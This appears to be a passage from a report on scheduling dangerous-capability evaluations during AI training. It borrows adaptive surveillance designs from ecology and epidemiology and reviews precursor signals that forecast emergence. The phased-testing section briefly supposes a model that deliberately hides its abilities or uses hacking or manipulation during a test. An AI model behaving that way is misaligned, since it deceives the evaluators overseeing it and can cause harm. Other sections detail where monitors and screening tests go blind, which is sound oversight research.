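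If every test is at the danger threshold, the evaluator can't see the model approaching it, so the developer has less time to prepare safeguards and less reason to pay for better tests. If the developer has set the threshold too high, harm may occur before any test gives a warning. Bova and colleagues illustrate these problems by reversing their example, so that sensitivity is 0.1 up to level 6 and high above it. With the strong tests, the lag rises from 0.5 to about 1.4. A model that has just reached the threshold at level 5 appears, on average, to be at about level 1.1.

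They recommend dividing each period's budget between tests near the current level and tests for more severe dangers. Their formulas can be used to compare some simple divisions. Suppose the budget allows a total sensitivity of 5, summed over all levels. The developer could then have a sensitivity of 0.5 throughout the scale, or 5 over a single level.

| Where the tests go | Apparent level when the true level is 5 | Miss probability | Lag if detected | Immediate alarm after a jump from 3 to 7 |
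|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly from 0 to 10 | 3.2 | 8% | 1.5 | 63% |
| Only below the threshold, 0 to 5 | 4.0 | 100% | None detected | 0% |
| Only just above it, 5 to 6 | 0 | 0.7% | 0.2 | 99% |
| Half from 0 to 5, half from 5 to 6 | 3.2 | 8% | 0.3 | 92% |

Tests below the threshold best track a model's approach to it but can't detect the crossing, while tests just above it detect nearly every crossing but give no warning beforehand. The half-and-half division tracks the approach as well as even coverage does, with only a fifth of the lag, and is much better at raising an immediate alarm after a jump from 3 to 7.

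Its weakness is that it has no tests beyond level 6. When the model reaches level 10, it appears to be at 5.5 on average, compared with 8.0 under even coverage. The developer must therefore build harder tests before the model reaches those levels. Bova and colleagues note that a developer who delays must spend more in less time and will know less about how fast the danger is rising. They add that competition between companies could cause such delays by reducing the time and money available for new tests.

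In the paper's model, a test that has missed a danger keeps missing it until someone changes the test, so repeating old tests can't fill gaps in testing. This assumption is too pessimistic for a test that missed by chance, since a repeat with fresh questions might succeed. It is more realistic for a test with the wrong tools or poor elicitation, which could miss the same capability every time.

### Doubts about the scale, false positives and sensitivity

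Both approaches depend on putting different things on one scale. This can work within a narrow subject. In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) used ten multiple-choice benchmarks and 6,612 checkpoints of small models, the largest with 1 billion parameters. Abilities estimated from the easier questions predicted performance on the harder ones fairly well. But on three benchmarks, their method failed to predict which training data would give the best model. They attribute this to the questions being nearly all alike in difficulty.

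A single scale is much less convincing for danger as a whole. A model can be good at hacking and poor at biology, and different snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 were strongest in different areas. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) warns that even within a benchmark, a single ability scale can miss changes in particular skills. Using several abilities gave She and Lin better results, but Hofmann and colleagues found that one ability per benchmark worked better. Separate scales for hacking, biology and other subjects are a reasonable starting point, but they leave out combinations. Bova and colleagues say that the greatest risks come from models with several dangerous abilities at once, such as long-term planning and deception, but leave such combinations for later work.

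The assumption of no false positives matters because the estimate is the highest positive result, so a single false positive at a high level can determine it. With 40 tests above the model's true level, each with a 1 per cent chance of a false positive, there is a 33 per cent chance that the model will look more dangerous than it is. The evaluator can reduce this risk by requiring several positive results at nearby levels or by repeating the test with fresh questions, but either rule makes the evaluation less sensitive.

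A model can produce a false positive because it saw the questions, or close copies of them, in training. *GIM* (2026) describes a benchmark with 615 public questions and 205 private ones. Its developers plan to review any model whose ability differs between the two sets by more than twice the standard error. Many of the questions are above the ability of the best model tested, so the benchmark can also measure further gains. A similar private set would be useful for testing dangerous capabilities, where a high score on a few hard questions could trigger an expensive full evaluation.

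The sensitivity r(y) is the hardest input to estimate. Bova and colleagues looked at published tests from two evaluation organisations, Apollo Research's tests of scheming and METR's tests of autonomous software work, and concluded that they couldn't readily turn the results into sensitivities. Evaluators combine several sets of tests, false positives are plausible, and the chance of a false negative can change as models improve. Measuring sensitivity at a given level also requires models known to have reached it, and for the most dangerous levels there may be none. The sensitivities in the worked example are therefore illustrative, and a developer can't use the resulting lags as forecasts. Item response theory has the same difficulty with questions that no model has yet answered.

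Partial credit can supply some evidence before a model can complete a hard task. METR gives credit for completed milestones on its hardest machine-learning research tasks, so the early stages are tests near the model's current level and the whole task is a test beyond it. The final stage may still be much harder than the earlier ones, so steady progress through the milestones doesn't reliably show when the model will finish the task.

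## Letting results set the schedule: adaptive designs from environmental monitoring

In an adaptive design, the evaluator uses past results to choose the next tests, following a rule fixed in advance. DE-CuSum is one example, because the number of checkpoints the evaluator skips depends on the latest scores. Ecologists and disease-control programmes also look for things that are rare, hard to detect and expensive to search for, and several teams have compared adaptive designs with fixed ones.

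A schedule can vary without being adaptive. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) tested a language model every 10 steps up to step 250 of reinforcement learning and every 50 steps after that, because performance often changes fastest early on. It fixed the switch in advance, so a sudden gain late in the run would not have brought the next test forward. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) skips checkpoints whenever training runs ahead of testing, so the gaps between tested checkpoints depend on how fast the tests run.

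An evaluator who sees an odd score on day 40 and orders extra tests is responding to a result without a preset rule. The extra tests may be sensible, but without one, nobody can simulate the plan beforehand to estimate how much testing it would require or how many false alarms it would produce.

Some adaptive designs use a trigger, a result that starts a further test. This needs only a measurement that takes little effort and tends to rise and fall with the quantity of interest. Other designs compare all the tests the evaluator could run next and pick those expected to give the most information, which requires a statistical model that can predict each test's probable result.

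### Triggers in ponds and sewers

Charney, Kubel and Eiseman (2015), in *Temporally Adaptive Sampling*, worked out a trigger for finding new populations of marbled salamanders in Massachusetts. They first surveyed 32 ponds in two successive years. The predicted time to find a larva differed more between years (36 minutes in 2009 and 13 in 2010) than between methods (31 minutes for the slowest and 18 for the fastest).

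They then simulated a programme with enough money for 400 pond surveys over five years. Each year the surveyors start with a "bellwether" pond, which has a known population, and calculate the chance that every remaining year will be worse than this one:

p = F^(y − 1)

Here F is the proportion of years that are worse than the current one at the bellwether, and y is the number of years left, including this one. If p is above 0.4, the surveyors spend the whole remaining budget at once; otherwise they wait. To trigger spending in the first year, that year has to be in roughly the best fifth at the bellwether, since 0.8⁴ is 0.41. With two years left, the current year only has to be better than the worst 40 per cent.

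The trigger raised the average number of new populations found from 23 to as many as 29 when the ponds had good and bad years together, but it did not help when each pond varied independently. Changing the threshold or adding more bellwethers made little difference.

A screening test is useful as a bellwether only if its scores rise when the dangerous capability emerges. Using all the survey effort at once makes sense when monitoring salamanders, because they live in the same ponds every year. But an evaluator who used all the testing effort on day 40 of training would have none left to detect a capability that emerged on day 41.

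Evaluators can also use results to choose which tests to replace. *Designing a typhoid environmental surveillance study* (Wang, Moe and colleagues, 2020) simulates sewage sampling in two wards of Kolkata with about 160,000 people. In the simulation, staff sample nine small groups of shared toilets, plus the pumping station that most of the sewage passes through. After every twelve weekly samples, they work out how many positive results the whole system would have lost without each group of toilets. They then replace the two groups that contributed least with two new ones picked at random, but always keep the pumping station.

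With 40 new infections a day, the typical chance of detecting typhoid rose from about 45 per cent to 90 per cent over 20 updates. With ten or fewer a day, the updates were close to random because the sites' results barely differed. An evaluator is in a similar position before a capability emerges, because nearly every test is negative and the results give little basis for choosing which tests to drop. The improvement was also slow, since 20 updates of twelve weeks take more than four and a half years. Sampling every three days worked about as well and would take two years.

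### Recording nine species at 133 sites

*Temporally adaptive acoustic sampling to maximize detection* (Balantic and Donovan, 2019) addresses a problem much like dividing tests among capabilities. In a pilot study in the Californian desert, the cost of sending recordings over the phone network limited each site to nine minutes of sound per day. Some of the target birds call at dawn in spring, coyotes at night, and Couch's spadefoot, a toad, after heavy rain, so a recorder that is off when one of them calls produces a false negative.

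Their algorithm sets a new schedule for each site every day:

1. Give each species a weight for its importance, and a target, such as a 95 per cent chance of recording it at least once if it is present.
2. Use the next day's weather forecast, the date and the phase of the moon to estimate each species' chance of calling in each hour.
3. Score each hour by multiplying each species' chance of calling by its weight and adding up the results.
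4. Record in the highest-scoring hour, and in the next one if there are minutes left over.
5. Update the chance that the recorder has caught each species at least once so far. If the chance on day i was pᵢ, the total after d days is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_d).
6. Reduce a species' weight as this total rises, and set it to zero once it reaches the target.

A species with a 10 per cent chance of being detected each day reaches the 95 per cent detection target after 29 days, and the recorder can then be used for species that are harder to detect.

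Balantic and Donovan simulated nine species at 133 sites throughout 2016 and compared the adaptive algorithm with fixed schedules of between 2 and 40 minutes a day. Over the full year, when both schedules reached the target, the adaptive one reached it 30 days earlier on average, and usually between 5 and 179 days earlier. The fixed schedule was faster only for the coyote at 20 minutes a day, by four days. In a separate simulation of March alone, the adaptive schedule's average lead was 11 days.

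The adaptive schedule's advantage was largest when recording time was short and for species that rarely call. The spadefoot reached its target only under the adaptive schedule. For common callers, the choice of schedule made almost no difference over a full year of recording at 40 minutes a day. Because all the species started with equal weights, most of the early recording time went to the noisiest ones. An evaluator who gave every capability the same weight could likewise spend the first weeks on whatever is easiest to detect.

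These results are probably optimistic, because the simulation used the same models to plan the recordings and to calculate their success, so the algorithm always had the correct probabilities. In the field, the models and the forecasts would sometimes be wrong. The algorithm also adapts only to how much useful recording has taken place, not to whether anyone heard the animal. Balantic and Donovan add that a fixed schedule may be better when researchers need to compare results between sites, and that an adaptive one has no advantage if there are few species or plenty of recording time.

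### Sudden damage at Scott Reef

Scott Reef, off north-western Australia, lost up to 80 per cent of its coral after a mass bleaching in 1998. Liyanaarachchige, Fisher and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive monitoring of coral health at Scott Reef*, asked which of its 21 survey sites, three at each of seven locations, the next survey needed. They fitted a statistical model to surveys from 1994 to 2016, with terms for the sudden drop in 1998 and for the change in trend afterwards. For each possible set of sites, they simulated many outcomes of the next survey and measured how far each one would shift the model's estimates. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also sets the speed of CUSUM. The expected information from a design d is then

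U(d) = average over simulated results of KL(estimates after the survey ‖ estimates before it)

They calculated this for two kinds of future, one with the conditions recorded at the next survey and one with both bleaching and cyclones at every location.

| Sites surveyed | Information kept, recorded conditions | Information kept, bleaching and cyclones |
|---|---|---|
| All 21 | 100% | 100% |
| 18, leaving out one location | 98–99% | 96–97% |
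| 7, one at each location | 86% | 71% |

The choice of which site to leave out hardly mattered. Cutting two-thirds of the sites lost a modest amount of information when conditions stayed familiar, but more than a quarter of it when damage occurred in new combinations. An evaluator could probably drop tests that duplicate one another, but should be slower to do so when the training recipe changes.

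The calculation depends on the underlying model, which includes sudden bleaching because the reef had already bleached. An evaluator who maximised expected information under a model in which capabilities only improve gradually would see little value in testing for a jump.

### What happened in the field

Australia changed its monitoring of water quality on the Great Barrier Reef in 2015 after a review. Lloyd-Jones, Kuhnert and colleagues examined the effect in *Sampling re-design increases power to detect change* (2022). In the areas they studied, sampling locations rose from 10 to 22, and visits rose from three a year to between five and twelve. The chance of detecting a 10 per cent yearly change over about five years increased for 23 of 24 combinations of area and measurement, by 34 per cent on average. For the same number of samples, adding locations helped more than adding visits.

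This was a one-off change of plan, with no rule fixed in advance, and a programme that takes far more samples should detect more. The exception was one form of phosphorus in one area, where the chance of detecting a trend fell, probably partly because two laboratories measured it differently. An evaluator who adds tests but changes the elicitation between checkpoints could have the same problem.

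The malaria programmes of Ghana and Mozambique hosted a trial of a truly adaptive design between 2022 and 2024. Sedda, Jalilian and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the Entomological Adaptive Surveillance Framework for malaria vector monitoring*, used past data to predict the number of mosquitoes at each possible site and the uncertainty of that prediction. They scaled both to run from 0 to 1 and gave each site a weight of

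½ × (predicted number + uncertainty)

A search algorithm then drew sites at random, favouring those with high weights, and looked for the set that best met the trial's aim of finding places where mosquito numbers were both high and uncertain. Staff removed sites they couldn't reach safely or afford. The team updated its choice of sites after a year in Mozambique and after six months in Ghana.

| Average mosquitoes per collection | Mozambique | Ghana |
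|---|---|---|
| Routine sites, all methods | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Adaptive sites, all methods | 8.6 | 4.4 |
| Adaptive sites before the update, mosquitoes landing on people | 11.7 | 9.1 |
| Adaptive sites after the update, same method | 3.9 | 10.1 |

Around a third of the routine sites were obsolete, meaning the statistical model would have been no worse without them, compared with 5 to 16 per cent of the adaptive sites. But the adaptive sites in the trial needed more work, particularly at first, and sites picked for their high predictions would be expected to have higher catches.

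The catches after the update are the better test of adaptation. They fell by two-thirds in Mozambique, where Sedda and colleagues conclude that the model had predicted too many hotspots. The small rise in Ghana could have been chance. The trial therefore supports using past data to place the first sites, but gives much weaker evidence that revising the choice of sites helps.

### The bias from looking where things look interesting

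In preferential sampling, surveyors choose where to measure based on what they expect to find there. Every adaptive design involves this to some degree. In *A brief review and guidance on the spatiotemporal sampling designs*, Jalilian, Mateu and Sedda (2024) recommend adaptive sampling for rare or clustered populations, but warn that ignoring how the sites were chosen can lead to misleading conclusions.

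If a city keeps its air pollution monitors on smoky streets and closes those on clean ones, the average reading will overstate the pollution that most people breathe. *Reducing estimation bias in adaptively changing monitoring networks with preferential site selection* (2014) develops a correction for such networks and applies it to black smoke in the UK from 1970 to 1996. Horvitz–Thompson estimation, one standard correction, weights each result by one divided by the site's chance of selection, so a site with a 1-in-25 chance stands for 25 sites. Weighting cannot correct for sites that had no chance of selection.

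Site selection can also produce a false decline. *Seasonal Differences in Extinction and Colonization Drive Occupancy Dynamics*, a study of a threatened amphibian, notes that if surveyors return only to sites where a species used to live, its numbers may seem to fall even when they are stable across the region, because the surveys record losses at the old sites but miss the new sites the species colonizes.

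Something similar happens with high test scores. If a model succeeds on 2 per cent of questions and five or more successes out of 50 trigger an alarm, the checkpoints that trigger it will have an average score of about 10 per cent, because the evaluator selected them for their high scores. A retest with fresh questions will average 2 per cent. An evaluator who compared the two scores might conclude that a capability had appeared and vanished, although the model never changed.

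The more serious problem is that trigger-based testing leaves no record of the emergences it misses. Suppose the screening test detects only half of all emergences, and the evaluator runs full evaluations only after a screening alarm. Every capability that the full evaluations confirm will have a positive screening result, so the screening test will appear to miss nothing. In simulations, *Accounting for preferential sampling in species distribution models* found that ignoring preferential sampling did the most damage where the species was scarce, which is also where surveyors go least.

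### A two-stage schedule for one training run

The same arithmetic can show how much effort a trigger would save during training. Suppose a run has 100 checkpoints and the developer is worried about one capability. A screening test takes 1 unit of effort and a full evaluation takes 200. At each checkpoint, the screening test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm before the capability emerges and a 90 per cent chance of detecting it afterwards. Every screening alarm triggers a full evaluation, which always gives the right answer.

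If the capability emerges near the end of the run, the expected costs are:

- 100 units for screening every checkpoint;
- 1,000 units for full evaluations of about five false alarms;
- 200 units for confirming the real one.

The total is 1,300 units, more than three-quarters of which goes to checking false alarms. Without screening, the same total would cover 6.5 full evaluations, or one every 15.4 checkpoints.

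If the screening test's errors are independent, each new checkpoint is a fresh chance to detect the capability. The average delay is then about 0.6 checkpoints (half an interval of waiting plus 0.11 of an interval for misses), compared with 7.7 for evenly spaced full evaluations. The chance of missing the capability three times in a row is 1 in 1,000.

If errors are independent, even a screening test with 50 per cent sensitivity is useful, because the average delay would be only 1.5 checkpoints. *Quantification of the Tradeoff between Test Sensitivity and Test Frequency* similarly found that frequent testing with a less sensitive test can control a COVID-19 epidemic if each test is cheap. False alarms are harder to tolerate. At a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent, the schedule would require 4,300 units. *Preventing COVID-19 outbreaks through surveillance testing in healthcare facilities* also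 found that tests with too many false positives quickly become unsuitable for regular use.

The number of false alarms varies by chance. About one run in 16 would have nine or more, which would take at least 1,800 units to check, and an evaluator who has used the whole budget can't follow up the real alarm. *AdaGEPA* (2026), which uses a low-compute comparison to decide when to validate a new prompt fully, begins a step only if the remaining budget can cover both stages. An evaluator could likewise set aside 200 units for the last alarm.

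Two-stage testing can also save money when developers choose between versions of an AI agent. *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026) reports competitive results from sparse tests during the search and a fuller check at the end, with about half the usual number of evaluations. Mistakes matter less in that setting than in testing for dangerous capabilities, because a developer who overlooks the best version can still use the second-best.

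The time a full evaluation takes also reduces the advantage. With a seven-day evaluation and one checkpoint a day, the delays become 7.6 days for the two-stage schedule and 14.7 days for the other. The two-stage schedule is then about twice as fast instead of twelve times as fast, unless the developer takes precautions, such as limiting internal use, as soon as the screening alarm sounds.

### When the screening test is blind

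Two different tests can both have 90 per cent sensitivity. One has a 10 per cent chance of missing any capability at each checkpoint. The other always detects nine capabilities out of ten and never detects the tenth. A developer who tried them on a large set of known capabilities would measure 90 per cent for both, but repeating the test would catch missed capabilities only with the first.

A screening test could realistically miss a capability altogether. For example, a set of short questions may reveal nothing about a model's ability to work alone for a week. *Indicators to identify cancer screening providers with suboptimal case detection* points out that the sensitivity of a medical screening test varies, since tests tend to be better at finding more developed disease. Similarly, a screening test that works on models with a mature capability may fail on one that has only just acquired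 it.

If the test cannot detect a capability, it has a 5 per cent chance of raising an alarm at each checkpoint, whether or not the capability has emerged. Only a false alarm can then trigger a full evaluation that finds it. The average wait from emergence to the next alarm is about 19.5 checkpoints if the run is long enough. If the capability emerges at a random point in a 100-checkpoint run, there is a 19 per cent chance that the run ends without another alarm.

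Making the screening test more specific makes this problem worse, because only false alarms expose the blind spot. Cutting false alarms to 1 per cent would reduce the evaluation effort the schedule requires from 1,300 units to 500, but raise the chance of missing a blind-spot capability from 19 to 63 per cent.

The solution is a scheduled minimum of full evaluations, which take place whatever the screening results. If there is one at least every M checkpoints, no capability that a full evaluation can detect will go unnoticed for more than M checkpoints. The square-root rule for spacing tests gives a value for M. If the screening test is blind to a share b of emergences, the scheduled evaluations have to catch only those, so h in the rule becomes bh:

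M = √(2c / bhk)

As before, c is the cost of a full evaluation, h the chance of emergence per checkpoint and k the harm from each checkpoint of delay. If b is 10 per cent, M is about 3.2 times the best interval without screening, so an evaluator who would otherwise run a full evaluation every 8 checkpoints can run one every 25. M becomes infinite only if b is exactly zero, which nobody can establish for a capability no model has had.

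To free up effort for the minimum, the evaluator can repeat each positive screening test with fresh questions and run a full evaluation only if both tests are positive. If the tests' errors are independent, the false alarm rate falls from 5 to 0.25 per cent, but sensitivity also falls, from 90 to 81 per cent. *Modeling Cervical Cancer Screening Strategies With Varying Levels of Human Papillomavirus Vaccination* found a similar trade-off, in which checking positives with a second test led to fewer false positives but more missed cases.

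Screening with repeats now uses about 105 units, the expected false alarms use 50, and the real alarm uses 200. That leaves enough for four scheduled full evaluations, at checkpoints 25, 50, 75 and 100.

| Plan | Expected cost | Average delay if screening works | Average delay if screening is blind | Longest delay if screening is blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full evaluations only | 1,300 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 15.4 |
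| Screening and triggers | 1,300 | 0.6 | 19.5 | No limit |
| Repeated screening, triggers and a scheduled minimum | 1,155 | 0.7 | 12.5 | 25 |

The third plan detects visible capabilities almost as fast as the second and limits the damage from a blind spot. Without the four scheduled evaluations, it would miss 88 per cent of blind-spot capabilities. Its remaining 145 units are most of what one false alarm would use. Repeating the test doesn't help against a false alarm with a lasting cause, such as a model that has just learned the answer format, because the second test would be positive too.

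The scheduled evaluations also help check the screening test, because nobody chose those checkpoints for their screening scores. If one reveals a capability that screening missed, the evaluator can replace the test. Sedda and colleagues similarly suggest placing some mosquito monitoring sites outside the predicted hotspots. *Optimising risk-based surveillance for early detection of invasive plant pathogens* found that concentrating surveillance on a few of the highest-risk areas generally didn't give the best chance of detecting a citrus disease, although more concentration was often better when detection methods were poorer.

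The guarantee covers only capabilities that full evaluations can find. Full evaluations and the screening test can miss the same capabilities, for example if both use the same weak tools. Detecting capabilities that nobody has named requires broader observation.

### Running the narrowest tests first

So far the order of the tests has depended on cost, but it should also depend on safety. A thorough test may let the model run code or send long messages to human graders. If the model has suddenly become very good at hacking or manipulation, and is inclined to use those skills, it could do harm during the test, before anyone has seen a score.

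Phased testing reduces this risk by starting with tests that give the model as little influence as possible. The first phase might be 100 hard multiple-choice questions, with software that blocks every output except the letters A to D. The developer pauses if the score is alarmingly high, and otherwise moves on to slightly less restricted tests, and only later to those with code execution or human readers. Most of the work is ordering existing tests and setting alarms for high scores.

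The cheapest tests are often the narrowest, so phased testing usually fits a two-stage schedule. An exception would be an automated hacking task that costs only a few dollars but requires the model to run code. It belongs in a later phase even if the developer could afford to run it at every checkpoint.

Multiple-choice tests are also weak evidence because models can guess and the format leaves out long tasks. A model that deliberately hides its abilities could score low in the first phase, and an extremely capable one might find a way to do harm even through a narrow test. A low first-phase score therefore doesn't justify cancelling a scheduled full evaluation, though a high score is a good reason to strengthen containment before running one.

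### Seasons, forecasts and a run that happens once

Ecologists can schedule surveys well partly because natural events recur in predictable patterns. Couch's spadefoot toad calls after rain, so a weather forecast gives surveyors a day's notice. Evaluators have no comparable forecast for when a capability will emerge. The pretraining loss at which an earlier model gained the capability may help them estimate the timing, and signals inside the network might eventually be used to trigger evaluations, but the timing can vary even between runs that differ only in their random seed.

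The targets don't transfer either. Balantic and Donovan assume that an animal is present all year, so evidence from different days adds up, and the algorithm can stop looking for a species once the recorder has had a 95 per cent chance of detecting it. But a capability may be absent for 60 checkpoints and present at the 61st. Negative results from the first 60 don't show whether it will be present at the next, so thorough earlier tests aren't a reason to drop a capability from the schedule.

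Most importantly, field programmes have time to learn from their results. The Mozambique team had a year of catches before it updated its choice of sites, and the sewage rule had 20 rounds to improve. A 100-day training run has room for at most 14 full week-long evaluations if the evaluator waits for each result before choosing the next test, and many of those results will be negative and give little guidance. The developer therefore has to set the triggers and the scheduled minimum before the run begins, and can rehearse them on stored checkpoints of earlier models. A rehearsal can show how often the triggers would have gone off and whether they would have caught capabilities that those models gained, but not whether they will catch one that no earlier model had.

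## Signals that appear before the capability

All the schedules so far detect a capability only once it shows up in test scores, so at best the detection delay is short. A precursor is a measurable feature of the model that appears before the capability. An evaluator who knows which precursor to look for can raise the alarm before the point of emergence. The lead time is how far the alarm precedes that point.

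A precursor is supposed to appear before the capability, so its alarm is false only if the capability never follows. If a run stops too soon, it is unclear whether the alarm was false, since more training might have produced the capability.

The warning also has to leave time to act. A rule that always raised the alarm one training step before emergence would rank runs perfectly by when they gain the capability, but it would be useless because the warning would come too late. A forecasting rule therefore needs two scores, one for how well it predicts which runs gain the capability sooner and one for its lead time.

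### Induction heads and what comes before them

The best-studied precursor belongs to a modest ability, continuing a repeated sequence, which Baherwani and colleagues tracked in Pythia. Models do this with induction heads. A head is one of the components that carry out attention, and an induction head needs help from another head in an earlier layer. Suppose a text mentions "Marta Ilves" and, a page later, "Marta" again:

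1. A previous-token head looks one token back from every position. At "Ilves", it records that the token before was "Marta".
2. At the second "Marta", the induction head searches for a position with that record. It finds "Ilves" and makes that token more probable as the next one.

*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that induction takes at least two heads working together and first appears in two-layer models. An induction head has nothing to search for until the previous-token head exists, so the previous-token head should form first. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) observed that order in a language model with 3 million parameters in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*.

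### A forecast for each run

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) turned this order of events into a forecasting rule. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers (the kind of network behind most language models) on an artificial language in which sequences recur. The runs differed only in their random seed. Howe counted the ability as present once the model's advantage on repeated text reached 2 nats (making the right token about seven times as probable) on two tests in a row. The rule raised an alarm when a score for how strongly a first-layer attention head attends to the preceding token reached 0.10.

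The ability emerged between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Runs that showed the precursor earlier also gained the ability earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would be a perfect match). The precursor appeared a median of 975 steps before the ability, or about 15 per cent of training.

A rule based on training loss had the same correlation, 0.977, when Howe chose its threshold with hindsight. But its median lead was only 50 steps, and in the worst case its alarm came 25 steps after the ability had emerged. Howe had planned to compare the rules on correlation alone, which would have made them look equally good. The model's small early gains at copying did not help predict when the ability would emerge (a correlation of −0.03).

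Howe used half of the runs to measure how far off the forecasts typically were, and set an interval that should contain about 90 per cent of emergences. The interval ran from 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm and contained all 15 emergences in the other half. This is a gain in precision, though the runs didn't vary much. Someone who had seen a few of them could have guessed step 6,525 every time and never been off by more than 875 steps.

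To measure false alarms, Howe also trained 15 networks that could not gain the ability. Ten learned the same language without any repetition, so they had nothing to learn the ability from, and five had only one layer. None set off the alarm. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model of this language has no use for the previous token unless sequences repeat. In the ten runs without repetition, the precursor's score never rose above 0.061, although Howe had expected the precursor to form.

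### Blind tests

Howe then fixed the rule in advance and applied it once to new runs with different settings:

| What changed | Emergences inside the forecast interval | False alarms in blocked runs |
|---|---|---|
| Wider network and less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| A new artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| A new learning rate, with a revised rule | 5 of 5 | None |

The median lead in the first two tests was again about 1,000 steps. The rule needed revising because a separate experiment had shown that the gap between precursor and ability varies. Halving the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) made the gap 2.27 times as long, and halving the amount of data per step made it 2.35 times as long.

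The ratio of the precursor's step to the emergence step varied much less than the gap between them. Across 80 runs, the precursor appeared at a median of 84.3 per cent of the time to emergence, with a range of 74 to 90 per cent. The revised rule therefore puts emergence at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm, and most probably at 1.19 times. Howe has no tested explanation for the ratio.

If a dangerous capability followed the same rule, a precursor on day 40 would mean emergence between about day 44 and day 54, most likely late on day 47. A week-long full evaluation that started when the precursor appeared would finish just before that most likely time. A precursor on day 10 would give only about two days' notice.

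Howe also examined saved checkpoints of public models. In OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, the precursor was present after 8 billion tokens and the ability by 12 billion. In the next generation, OLMo-2, the precursor was present at 1 billion tokens and the ability at 21 billion. These results suggest that the order holds beyond artificial languages, but the checkpoints are too far apart to show how long before the ability the precursor appeared. Public families also usually have only one run per configuration, so they can't show whether the precursor would predict differences between otherwise identical runs.

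### False alarms when the precursor has another use

Howe then designed a language in which the next token depends partly on the previous one, so that a previous-token head is useful even without repetition. With this language, the precursor set off the alarm in all ten blocked runs, between steps 650 and 4,400.

Howe repaired the rule so that the alarm went off only if, at the same test, the precursor was present and the model had begun to improve slightly at copying. Neither signal was reliable alone, since early copying gains also caused brief false alarms in two of ten runs. The combined rule gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs, put the ten successful runs in perfect order, and had a median lead of 1,900 steps.

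The combined rule raised no false alarms in the project's 33 blocked runs. Howe calls this "certified", but 33 runs is a small sample for that claim. If the true false-alarm rate were 9 per cent, there would still be about a 1-in-20 chance of seeing none. The blocked runs also cover only the kinds of false alarm that Howe thought of.

### Monitors that failed when training changed

The other half of Howe's project used 466 runs of small networks that show grokking, a long delay before a network generalises. Some networks learned modular arithmetic and others handwritten digits. Earlier experiments had altered the training in many of the runs, which shifted the time of generalisation by a factor of up to 100.

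On ordinary digit runs, a monitor that combined several signals gave a median lead of 10,400 steps, or 60 per cent of the delay, with no false alarms in runs that could not generalise. Howe then tuned monitors on ordinary runs only and applied them to the altered ones. A monitor based on the overall size of the weights gave no lead, and the combined monitor also failed. The combined monitor's low false-alarm rate had depended on the size of the weights, because ordinary runs never generalised while that size stayed at certain levels. The altered training held the weights at those levels, but the networks still generalised.

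A simpler probe, which measured only what the network represented, still gave between 4,400 and 16,400 steps of warning, but it was prone to false alarms in runs that only resembled successful ones. Howe improved the result by combining the probe with limits on weight size. These limits came from earlier experiments on what makes generalisation possible, instead of being fitted to the ordinary runs. This version had no misses and still gave 12,400 steps of warning.

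Other attempts failed. Thresholds fitted to arithmetic didn't work on digits, and thresholds fitted to digits didn't work on arithmetic. On one set of arithmetic runs, no monitor could keep false alarms to 5 per cent, because the blocked runs showed more apparent progress than the successful runs did before they succeeded. Tuning a monitor to avoid false alarms on past runs may therefore cause it to miss emergence in new ones.

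### Other signals inside the network

Several researchers have proposed precursors for grokking that don't require knowing which heads do what. Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, groups held-out examples by their correct answer and compares how far apart the groups are, inside the network, with how spread out each group is:

ratio = average squared distance between group centres / average squared distance from an example to its own centre

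The alarm goes off when the ratio reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. Golwala compared this alarm with two older signals on eight runs of modular multiplication. A negative lead means the alarm came after the network had generalised.

| Signal | Mean lead, steps | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of distances | 950 | 500 to 1,300 |
| Fall in the size of the weights | −450 | −900 to −200 |
| Slow-moving average of the gradient | −1,862 | −6,500 to 2,300 |

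The ratio is clearly the best of the three here. It is much less useful for predicting when a model will generalise, because its lead varied from 9 per cent of the time to generalisation for addition to 32 per cent for division and 73 per cent for a harder task on combining permutations. These leads also come from runs that did generalise, so they can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate.

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, measures how much the order of training updates matters. Xu updates the network on data batch A and then batch B, returns it to its earlier state, and updates it on B and then A. If the two results differ a lot, the loss surface around the network is strongly curved. On a task of turning commands such as "jump twice" into actions, this difference rose sharply before generalisation in 11 of 12 runs, and the twelfth run generalised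 without any signal.

The signal's lead can be as long as 97 per cent of the time to generalisation, but a very early alarm may be of little use in predicting when the capability will appear. In three runs with the same learning rate, the signal appeared at steps 1,000, 1,500 and 1,500, and generalisation followed at steps 1,800, 4,000 and 16,000. Xu also reports that in earlier arithmetic experiments, curvature grew 30- to 50-fold in networks that never generalised. The alarm requires a tenfold rise in curvature and a minimum level, so these networks would meet at least the first condition.

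Spectral measures summarise how the weights, or changes in them, are spread over different directions. In Xu's experiments, training at first moved the weights mainly along one direction. On a bracket-matching task, that concentration began to fall before the network generalised, but on the command task it rose throughout. A spectral probe also produced the most striking failure in Howe's project. It seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but then raised false alarms on fresh blocked runs. Howe concluded that it had mostly been detecting the altered training.

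The local learning coefficient, λ, describes how many nearby settings of the weights work almost as well as the current one. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the current loss. As ε shrinks, V shrinks roughly in proportion to

ε^λ

so a low λ means that many alternatives work about equally well. Researchers estimate λ by making small random moves around a checkpoint and measuring how much the loss rises on average. Hoogland and colleagues found that plateaus in λ divided the training of their small language model into five stages, most of which matched a recognisable change, such as learning common phrases or forming induction heads.

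They located those plateaus by smoothing the whole curve after training. During a live run, an evaluator can't tell a plateau from a period of slow change until the curve moves again. Barez and colleagues report that nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition before it happened.

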